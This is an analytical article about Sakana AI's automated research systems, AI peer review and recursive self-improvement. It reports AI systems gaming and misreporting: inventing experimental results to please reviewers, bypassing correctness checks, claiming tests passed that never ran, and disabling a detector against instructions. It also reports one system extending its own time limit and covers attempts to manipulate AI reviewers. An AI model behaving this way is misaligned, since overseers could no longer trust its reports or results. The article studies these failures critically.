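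Each node of the tree is one experiment, with its plan, program and results. The system marks a node as buggy if its program crashes or if a model that can read images flags its plots as unclear or misleading. It then picks several nodes to extend in parallel. With a set probability, it picks a buggy node to repair. Otherwise, it refines the working node that a language model rates most promising.

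The search has four stages, and the best node of each becomes the starting point of the next:

1. Build a basic working prototype.
2. Tune the settings until training is stable on at least two datasets.
3. Carry out the main research plan until the computing budget runs out.
4. Run ablation studies, which remove or change one part of a method to see what it contributes.

In one run, the system tested whether slowing down some of a network's learning would stop it from relying on shortcuts. It started with handwritten digits whose colours revealed the answer. In later nodes, it fixed a crash, balanced the colours, and added photographs of celebrities and birds. The system also repeats its best experiments with different random numbers to measure how much the results vary. It takes from several hours to more than fifteen to produce a paper.

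### The workshop test

In 2025, the team submitted three papers written by the later version of The AI Scientist to *I Can't Believe It's Not Better*, a workshop for negative results and unexpected findings at ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference. The workshop's organisers and a university ethics board had given permission.

People chose which papers to submit to the workshop. The system generated about twenty ideas on the workshop's theme, and about twenty more after the researchers changed the prompt to favour practical fields such as agriculture and public health. The researchers picked three of these ideas, had the system run each one several times, and read the finished papers to choose the best one for each idea. They checked that the code ran and matched the idea, but changed nothing in the code, results or text.

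The workshop reviewed 43 papers, including these three. The reviewers knew that some came from an AI system, but not which, and they could decline to review such papers. One of the three received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, which put it in the top 45% of submissions. The organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it. The other two fell short of acceptance. The team withdrew the successful paper, as it had agreed to do before submitting, because the field had no standards yet for publishing AI-generated papers.

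The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. At the workshop's rate, three average papers have a 97% chance of at least one acceptance. Even if each paper had only a 30% chance, at least one would be accepted about two times in three. So the system can write an acceptable workshop paper, but the test doesn't show how often. Yamada and colleagues say they only set out to show that it can.

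Lu and colleagues argue in *Nature* that the human selection only saved money, since the same papers would have existed without it. That is true, but somebody would still have had to find them. Turning all forty ideas into papers and submitting every one would have roughly doubled the workshop's reviewing load.

The successful paper reported that a technique had failed. The technique penalised a network for changing its internal representation too much from one symbol to the next, in the hope that it would learn to combine familiar parts in new ways. When the team inspected the code, it found that about 57% of the data overlapped between the training and test sets, which makes the result much less reliable. It also found that the paper's description could mislead readers about which part of the network the penalty applied to. Two reviewers let the team publish their reviews. The one who gave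 the 7 had misunderstood the penalty in this way. The other gave a 6 and chose a confidence rating that meant they had quite likely not understood central parts of the paper. Neither mentioned the overlap. The team judged that this paper deserved a place at the workshop, but that none of the three met the standard of the main conference.

### The Automated Reviewer

Human reviewers can't read every paper the system produces, so the claims about its progress depend on the Automated Reviewer. The current version uses OpenAI's o4-mini to write five reviews and combine them into a decision. Lu and colleagues tested it on ICLR papers whose acceptance or rejection is public. Their figures for human reviewers come from a 2021 experiment at NeurIPS, in which two committees judged the same papers independently. They acknowledge that the comparison is inexact because the two conferences received different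 papers.

| | Human reviewers | Automated Reviewer, papers from 2017–2024 | Automated Reviewer, papers from 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| False-positive rate (bad papers accepted) | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| False-negative rate (good papers rejected) | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

"Good" here means only that the conference, or the other committee, accepted the paper. The 2025 papers are the fairer test, because o4-mini can't have seen the decisions on them in training. Balanced accuracy averages the share of good papers that a reviewer accepts and the share of bad papers that it rejects:

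balanced accuracy = ½ [(1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − false-positive rate)]

For the Automated Reviewer on the 2025 papers, this is ½ (0.83 + 0.48), and for human reviewers it is ½ (0.48 + 0.83). The results are equal because the two error rates are swapped. Human reviewers reject about half of the good papers, and the Automated Reviewer accepts about half of the bad ones.

The difference matters most when good papers are rare. If one generated paper in ten deserved acceptance, only about 15% of the papers accepted by the Automated Reviewer would be good, compared with 24% of those accepted by human reviewers.

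Sakana AI stresses that its reviewer beats humans on another measure, the F1 score, by 0.62 to 0.49 on the older papers. But F1 does not count correct rejections, so it favours lenient reviewers. The conference had accepted 44% of the 2025 sample, and a program that accepted every paper in it would score 0.61.

Lu and colleagues used this reviewer to compare papers written with models released between 2023 and 2025. Papers from newer models scored higher, and release date accounted for about half of the variation in scores. Scores also rose with the number of experiments in the tree, though they stayed around 4 or below. Sakana AI calls the link with better models a scaling law, though release date predicts scores much less closely than computing power predicts a model's error.

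Leniency alone wouldn't produce such a trend, since a reviewer that raises every score equally can still rank papers. But leniency does make a score near the threshold weak evidence that a paper is good. A bigger problem is that newer models also write better and the reviewer is given only the finished paper, so higher scores could come from better research, better presentation or both.

Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025), in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, scored public papers from both versions of The AI Scientist with a different reviewer, DeepReviewer, a model trained to review papers. Ten papers from the first version averaged 3.30, and three from the second averaged 2.75. These samples are too small to show that the second version is worse, but they don't support the idea that it is better.

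### An independent test of the first version

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, tested the 2024 version on recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. They wanted to reduce the energy these programs use, and supplied a template and two ideas. The AI Scientist generated ten more ideas and rated all twelve as novel, although several were known techniques, including micro-batching, which processes training data in small groups.

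Five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors. The other seven produced papers with a median of five references, and four of those papers contained wrong or invented numbers. In one experiment, the system was supposed to try four settings of a testing method but left the setting at 2 throughout. It also failed to rerun the standard method, which made the new method look better than it could be.

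The seven papers cost $42 in model fees, or $6 each, and each took about 3.5 hours of human labour. Beel and colleagues found Sakana's figure of about $15 a paper realistic for more demanding work. They compared the results to the work of a student rushing to finish an assignment, but considered this level of automation remarkable.

The test was small and used GPT-4o, which works poorly with the system. In the team's own 2024 runs with that model, only 45 of 154 ideas became papers, a lower rate than Beel and colleagues achieved. The early Automated Reviewer, also built on GPT-4o, was harsh. It rejected all seven generated papers but missed their worst flaws. It also rejected nine of ten papers by humans, four of which human reviewers had accepted. Changing the model or the score threshold can evidently make a strict reviewer lenient.

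The later version addresses several of these faults. It searches the literature while forming ideas, repeats experiments, checks its plots and uses stronger models. But the remaining failures listed in *Nature* overlap heavily with those Beel and colleagues found: naive ideas, faulty implementations, a lack of rigour and inaccurate citations.

### Invented results and wrong explanations

Miyai and colleagues built Jr. AI Scientist on the second version of Sakana's AI Scientist. It starts from a published paper and its code and tries to improve on the method. During development, when an AI reviewer criticized a draft for having too few ablation studies, the writing program often invented some, and the review score went up. This is reward hacking, since the flawed reviewer rewarded made-up results. Telling the program not to invent data wasn't enough to stop it. Supplying the real results in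 a clear, structured form helped more, but some drafts still described experiments that never took place. In one batch, the highest-scoring papers contained more invented numbers and claims than the paper the researchers chose.

Other work suggests that the problem is general. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment called BadScientist, in which AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of papers that reported fabricated experiments. Some reviewers raised concerns about integrity but still gave a passing score. The paper also cites an audit of automated research for flaws that a finished paper can hide. The auditor was right 53.7% of the time when it had only the manuscript, little better than chance, and 81.5% of the time when it had access to files from the research process. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) identifies four such flaws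 in AI scientist systems: unsuitable benchmarks, leaked test data, misused measures, and choosing which results to report after seeing them.

The obvious remedy is to review the code as well as the paper. *ScientistOne* (2026) presents an audit that compares a paper's method with its code, verifies the references, and can trace each number to an entry in the experimental log. Chen (2026), in *Review the Code, Not the Story*, proposes that conferences run the authors' code and give human reviewers a report that links each claim to evidence.

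Such checks may miss a wrong explanation for a correct number. In *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Eulig, 2026), AI agents searched for a way to tell two kinds of particle apart in a simulated light detector. In 4 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6, and 3 of 8 with two other models, the agent got a result that looked right but defended it with physics that its own data contradicted, or claimed it held more widely than the data showed. None of the five agents without hints found a timing measure that worked across the range of distances, while all five given the right formula applied it correctly. This was one task with few runs, but it suggests these agents found it easier to carry out an experiment than to understand it.

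### Where automated research stands

Jr. AI Scientist got much better reviews than the system it was based on. DeepReviewer gave Jr. AI Scientist's three selected papers an average score of 5.75 and all 18 of its generated papers an average of 5.30. But DeepReviewer can't compare a paper with the real results. Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers written mainly by AI, rejected papers by an earlier version of Jr. AI Scientist. The conference's AI reviewers found the work technically sound, but the gains over existing methods small and the ideas only moderately new.

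Ideas that work are also rare. Miyai and colleagues needed about ten ideas for each one that succeeded, even though they were only trying to improve an existing method. They cite a larger project, DeepScientist, in which about 5,000 generated ideas led to 21 real advances.

In *Nature*, Lu and colleagues predict that many coding and debugging failures may soon disappear. They cite an estimate that the length of the tasks AI can reliably complete doubles every seven months. They are less sure that invented facts and overconfidence will disappear, and these could keep people from trusting the output. They also don't know whether AI can make great conceptual leaps.

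That makes checking the likely bottleneck. Mathematics has an advantage because a computer can check a formal proof line by line. No program can certify the conclusion of a machine-learning experiment that way, so somebody still has to compare the paper with the code and the results. The 2024 version could already write hundreds of papers in a week, far more than a research group could check that carefully.

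### Pressure on peer review

ICLR 2026 received 19,525 valid submissions and needed 76,139 reviews, about four per paper. At $15 each, someone could generate another 19,525 papers for less than $300,000. Reviewers already use AI to cope. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites an estimate by the detection company Pangram Labs that AI wrote all of the text in 21% of the conference's reviews. The true share is uncertain because detectors often flag reviews that people wrote and then polished with AI, as *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) notes.

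Liu and colleagues use a simple model to show how low-effort papers and low-effort reviews can reinforce each other. Let *x* be the share of authors who write mainly to get accepted, and *y* the share of reviews that rely on superficial signs of quality. The advantage of writing for acceptance over exploratory research is α + β*y*, and the advantage of superficial over careful reviewing is γ + κ*x*. If α and γ are negative but α + β and γ + κ are positive, the community can settle into either of two stable states. In one, authors explore and reviewers read carefully. In the other, authors write for acceptance and reviewers judge superficially, and neither group gains by changing its habits alone. With α = −1 and β = 2, for example, writing for acceptance has the advantage once more than half of reviews are superficial. The model doesn't predict that any particular conference will reach the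 second state, but it implies that a temporary push for careful reviewing could have a lasting effect.

In 2024 Ha and his co-authors warned that automated papers could overwhelm reviewers, and said that anyone submitting a paper or review written largely by AI must label it. For the workshop test they obtained consent and withdrew the successful paper. Sakana AI now watermarks the system's papers and recommends that others do the same. It also wants the research community to agree on norms for AI-generated work. Yamada and colleagues leave open whether authors should disclose AI's role before review, or only afterwards so that reviewers judge the work on its merits.

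These measures made the experiment responsible, but they do little to stop people who want to cheat. The code is open, so a user can presumably remove the watermark, and nobody has to ask a conference for consent. Making reviews public may help more. In a survey cited by *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, more than 2,000 machine-learning researchers saw public reviews as a deterrent to careless AI-written papers and reviews, but they were divided on whether conferences should provide official AI reviews.

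Agents4Science combined official AI reviews with human ones. According to *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025), three AI models screened the submissions, and human experts then reviewed the best 79 without seeing the AI reviews. A separate automated check found attempts to manipulate the AI reviewers in two papers.

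## Self-improving AI and Ha's position on risk

The AI Scientist does research on machine learning, so its findings could in principle help build a better AI Scientist. This would be a form of recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI improves the systems or methods that produce the next, better AI. Sakana AI opened an RSI Lab in Tokyo in June 2026. According to a Sakana AI job advertisement, the lab's researchers work directly with Ha.

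### The lab's plan

In its announcement, Sakana AI describes four phases. The lab will first build models for agents (programs that use tools to carry out long tasks) instead of for chat. These models will then run an AI Scientist. In the third phase, agents will write, test and verify the code of the models they run on, which would start a cycle of upgrades. The last phase is "Democratized AI", in which countries and institutions without giant data centres build the systems they need. Sakana AI believes self-improvement can work on "modest, sample-efficient compute" and wants it to become a public good.

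The last phase depends on more than efficient self-improvement. Large companies can use efficient methods too, and they have far more computing power.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Decades ago, Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove mathematically that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical for real software. In 2025, researchers from Sakana and Jeff Clune's laboratory at the University of British Columbia replaced the proof with a test. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* lists Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu, Cong Lu, Robert Lange and Clune as authors, but not Ha.

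The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent: a foundation model plus Python code that gives the model tools and a way of working. It improves through a loop:

1. Choose an agent from an archive of earlier versions.
2. Have that agent propose and write a change to its own code.
3. Test the changed agent on programming problems.
4. Add it to the archive, so that later versions can build on it.

Sakana's other self-improvement systems also propose programs, test them, keep some and vary them. As in The AI Scientist, a language model writes the variations. The archive also keeps agents that aren't currently the best. Some ancestors of the final agent scored lower than their parents, so a search that kept only the best agent would have discarded them.

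The agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, which tests whether agents can fix real problems in public software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a coding test in several programming languages. The agent gave itself better editing tools, a step for checking its fixes, and a record of what it had already tried, and it learned to write several solutions and pick the best. A control version without self-improvement did far worse, and a version without the archive also fell short.

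The gains carried over to other models and programming languages. The researchers ran the search with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the resulting agent also did better when they swapped in o3-mini or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An agent evolved on Python problems also did better in Rust, C++ and Go.

But the foundation model's weights never changed. The loop improved the software around the model, which is well short of the lab's third phase, and the researchers leave improving the model's training for future work. They argue that a better coding agent is also better at improving itself, because rewriting an agent is a coding task. The control experiment supports this, though only over the range they tested.

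### How far modest computing goes

DiscoPOP, from 2024, came closer to improving training itself. Working with Oxford and Cambridge, Sakana AI had a language model invent methods for preference optimization, which trains a model to give answers people prefer. DiscoPOP was the best of these methods, and Sakana describes it as state of the art.

ShinkaEvolve (2025) makes the search more efficient by filtering out proposals too similar to earlier ones. It solved an optimization problem with only 150 samples. ALE-Agent writes programs for contests in which nobody can compute the perfect answer. It came 21st among about 1,000 people in May 2025 and later won a contest with 804 human participants, using $1,300 of computing, according to Sakana AI.

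These are impressive results at a low price, but Sakana's explanation of them is inconsistent. In the RSI Lab announcement, Sakana credits ALE-Agent's win partly to "massive inference-time scaling", meaning a lot of computation while solving the problem, but later denies that the agent won "by burning more inference". The Darwin Gödel Machine paper also reports that its system improves more when it has more computing power. Like Sakana's merged models, these systems rely on models that others paid to train, and the low price doesn't include that cost.

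Large companies already use similar loops. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an agent for designing algorithms, improved scheduling in Google's data centres and recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing power, according to WinBuzzer's *Sakana AI Opens Lab For Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) describes growing interest in self-improvement among start-ups and leading laboratories. The Decoder's *Sakana AI bets AI that improves itself* and Riethmüller's *AIs that program themselves* both question whether self-improvement can offset the advantage of large data centres.

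Akiba's formula, computing power multiplied by research efficiency, suggests that if Sakana publishes a method that doubles efficiency, richer rivals can adopt it and keep their lead. Everyone can reach a given level of ability more cheaply, which would help a country like Japan, but the gap at the frontier stays the same. To narrow it, Sakana would need to keep its methods secret or find ones that help small laboratories more than large ones.

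### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, Sakana announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which seemed to be a large step towards self-improvement. The system wrote kernels for CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its chips. Kernels are small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication. Faster kernels make it cheaper to train the next model, which could then write better kernels. Jack Clark, in *Import AI 401*, expected this effect to compound across the field.

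The system translated code from PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, into kernels and then evolved them, sometimes by combining two good ones. The company claimed that its kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch (Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*). The company had already caught the system cheating once, by reusing results from an earlier PyTorch run, and had discarded those scores. It also released more than 17,000 kernels so others could check them.

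A user on X soon measured a threefold slowdown, and Lucas Beyer, then at OpenAI, found a subtle error in the code, according to TechCrunch's *Sakana walks back claims*. The system had also used a flaw in the evaluation program to avoid the correctness check in some cases, which Clark credits a user with spotting. Sakana confirmed the flaw, said the system could exploit other flaws too, and apologised "for our oversight". It tightened the tests and promised to revise the paper.

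Ha then gave a much lower estimate. Techmeme's summary of a Nikkei Asia interview quotes him as saying that the system "cheated" and that preliminary results suggested a gain "closer to the 10% to 100% level", which would make the kernels 1.1 to 2 times as fast as PyTorch. Sakana had originally reported speedups in this range for two whole image-recognition networks (24% and 40%), but the far larger numbers for single operations made the headline.

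Lange, Sun and colleagues, including Ha, presented the revised work in September 2025 in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. They introduced robust-kbench, a benchmark that tests kernels under more varied conditions, and used language models to filter out incorrect kernels before running them on a chip. They still report kernels faster than PyTorch for practical uses, but the abstract does not claim a 10- to 100-fold speedup.

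A better benchmark may only delay the problem. *KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, reports that in another benchmark for AI-written kernels, new exploits appear after each fix and are often harder to detect.

Large speedups are still possible. In 2026, Claude Fable 5 wrote a kernel that ran 18.7 times faster than the reference program, according to the maker of an independent benchmark, who was seeking funding for it on Manifund. The benchmark publishes a full transcript of every run. It also scores kernels against the chip's maximum speed, because a mediocre kernel looks good when compared with a slow reference program. Sakana's goal was reasonable, but the company had trusted a score that its own system could manipulate.

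### Exploits inside a self-improvement loop

The same thing happened in Sakana's other systems. After The AI Scientist edited its run script to get more time, Lu and colleagues recommended running it in an isolated environment with restricted internet access and limits on storage. These precautions limit the damage a program can do but don't establish whether its results are valid.

In some runs, the Darwin Gödel Machine reported that its code had passed tests it had never run. It later relied on its own false report when judging its changes. The researchers then rewarded it for fixing this behaviour. Many versions offered real solutions. Others disabled the method used to detect the behaviour, despite explicit instructions to leave it alone, and one of these got a perfect score.

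The researchers caught this because they keep a record of every change. They also isolate the system, supervise it and strictly limit its access to the web. They say this case was easy to detect and that preventing such behaviour needs more work.

Undetected exploits matter more in a loop than in a single experiment, because an agent with a false score can become the parent of later agents. Suppose each change has a 1% chance of introducing an exploit that nobody notices, independently of the others. The chance of at least one in a line of 100 changes is

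1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

More capable agents may also find more exploits. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent trained to play the dungeon game NetHack using a language model's assessment of progress. It appeared to complete its task of reaching the Oracle, a character several levels down, in 40% of games. In fact, it stayed on the first level and ate a mould that causes hallucinations, until a nearby monster looked like the Oracle. Earlier agents tested in this environment had not found the trick.

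### Reasons to continue and reasons to slow down

Sakana AI acknowledges these dangers in the RSI Lab announcement. It has seen systems drift into unfamiliar conditions, changes pass benchmarks but fail in use, and agents get around their constraints. It calls such failures the central engineering problem of self-improvement. It promises to publish openly, including negative results, and to build in "verifiable safeguards from the start".

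The CUDA correction gives some reason to believe the promise about negative results, although outsiders had to find the errors first. The promise about safeguards is harder to assess because Sakana AI doesn't specify in the announcement what the safeguards are, who will verify them, or what would make the lab stop.

Clune gives a fuller defence of such research in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*. He says he has lost sleep over the dangers, but he thinks the likely benefits, such as cures for disease, outweigh them. He also believes that humanity will inevitably build self-improving AI, so people who care about safety should take part. His third reason is that the same methods can make AI safer by automatically finding a model's weaknesses. Clune has a financial interest in the field because he co-founded the company Recursive Superintelligence.

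His example, Rainbow Teaming, evolves prompts that make a model give unsafe answers, so that developers can fix the weaknesses. But automated safety research can fail in the same way as the systems it is meant to check. Dharna and colleagues, who include Clune, report that an early version of the method also produced prompts whose harmless answers were wrongly judged unsafe by the model that assessed them. These useless prompts filled the archive until the researchers changed the judging method.

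Anthropic has put more weight on the danger of moving too fast. According to The Decoder, the company warned in 2026 that AI capable of full self-improvement could drive its own development too quickly for institutions to keep up. The company does not think such AI exists yet, but it has raised the possibility of a global pause in frontier development. Riethmüller reports that Anthropic has called for a coordinated slowdown because humans could lose control.

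Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI, which directly slows the self-improvement cycle.

The training delay may have little effect on the field. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. This supports Clune's view that others will carry on if one laboratory holds back, but it is also a reason to coordinate. Even if self-improving AI is inevitable, its arrival could be delayed, and the extra time would be valuable if researchers used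 it to develop better checks.

US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but it has not become law. The bill would pause advanced AI development and outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain precursor traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

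Such a ban would need to define self-improvement carefully. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own code but can't retrain its model, while DiscoPOP improves how other models learn. Google's scheduling agent frees computing power that the company could use to train the agent's successor. A definition broad enough to include all three might cover much ordinary software work, since engineers at AI companies already use AI to write code.

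### Whether low computing needs make control easier

A search that needs few samples is easier to supervise. One person could read all 150 programs from a ShinkaEvolve run, but nobody could carefully read a million. Cheap experiments also let universities and small companies check large companies' claims. If self-improving AI gave its owner great power, many people would prefer that no single company had it.

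A pause, however, would be much harder to enforce if self-improvement needed only $1,300 rather than giant data centres, because governments would have to watch almost everyone instead of a few companies. Rules based on training computation could also fail to cover self-improvement. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its SWE-bench score without any training, so its improvement would add nothing to that total.

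For now, the cheap systems depend on expensive models, so regulators can also act on those models. A company that sells access to a model can monitor how customers use it and cut them off. Once the company releases the weights, it can do neither, and users can remove the safeguards. The danger of low-cost self-improvement therefore depends heavily on how capable the best open models are.

Releasing methods and results openly carries different risks from releasing weights. Publishing the CUDA kernels let outsiders correct a false claim within days, and publishing negative results would help other laboratories recognise the same failures. The case for openness is less clear in security research. In Digital Red Queen, a 2026 project with MIT, language models wrote programs that competed for control of a simulated computer. Sakana AI hopes to extend the approach to agents that find, exploit and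 repair software flaws. Defenders could use such agents to fix their systems, but attackers could use them to exploit flaws before the repairs were ready.

Sakana's planned release of Sawara Small's weights will be irreversible too. If the model is no more capable than open models already available, it will add little risk. That reasoning weakens if the RSI Lab succeeds and later Sawara models can improve themselves.

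### What Ha has said

Ha has said little publicly about catastrophic risk or regulation. The danger he described to AFP, that a foreign provider might switch off its models, was commercial and political. In Sakana AI's announcement of its work with Nvidia, he welcomed the chance to build Fugu models "by incorporating leading open-weights models like Nemotron". This shows that he wants to use open models in his products, but not whether he thinks developers should release the weights of very powerful ones.

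Ha's 2026 interview with Tim Romero, host of the podcast *Disrupting Japan*, is mainly about business. One topic is how to design AI tools so that office workers don't hand their decisions over to the AI. This is a form of human control, but it is only distantly related to whether a laboratory should let AI redesign itself.

In a 2024 paper with Ha as a senior author, Lu and colleagues went further. They warned that a system like The AI Scientist could create dangerous malware, or dangerous biological materials if it had access to an automated laboratory, even if its operators didn't intend it. Ha shares responsibility for that warning, but neither it nor the RSI Lab's promises show whether he would support a pause or a legal ban.
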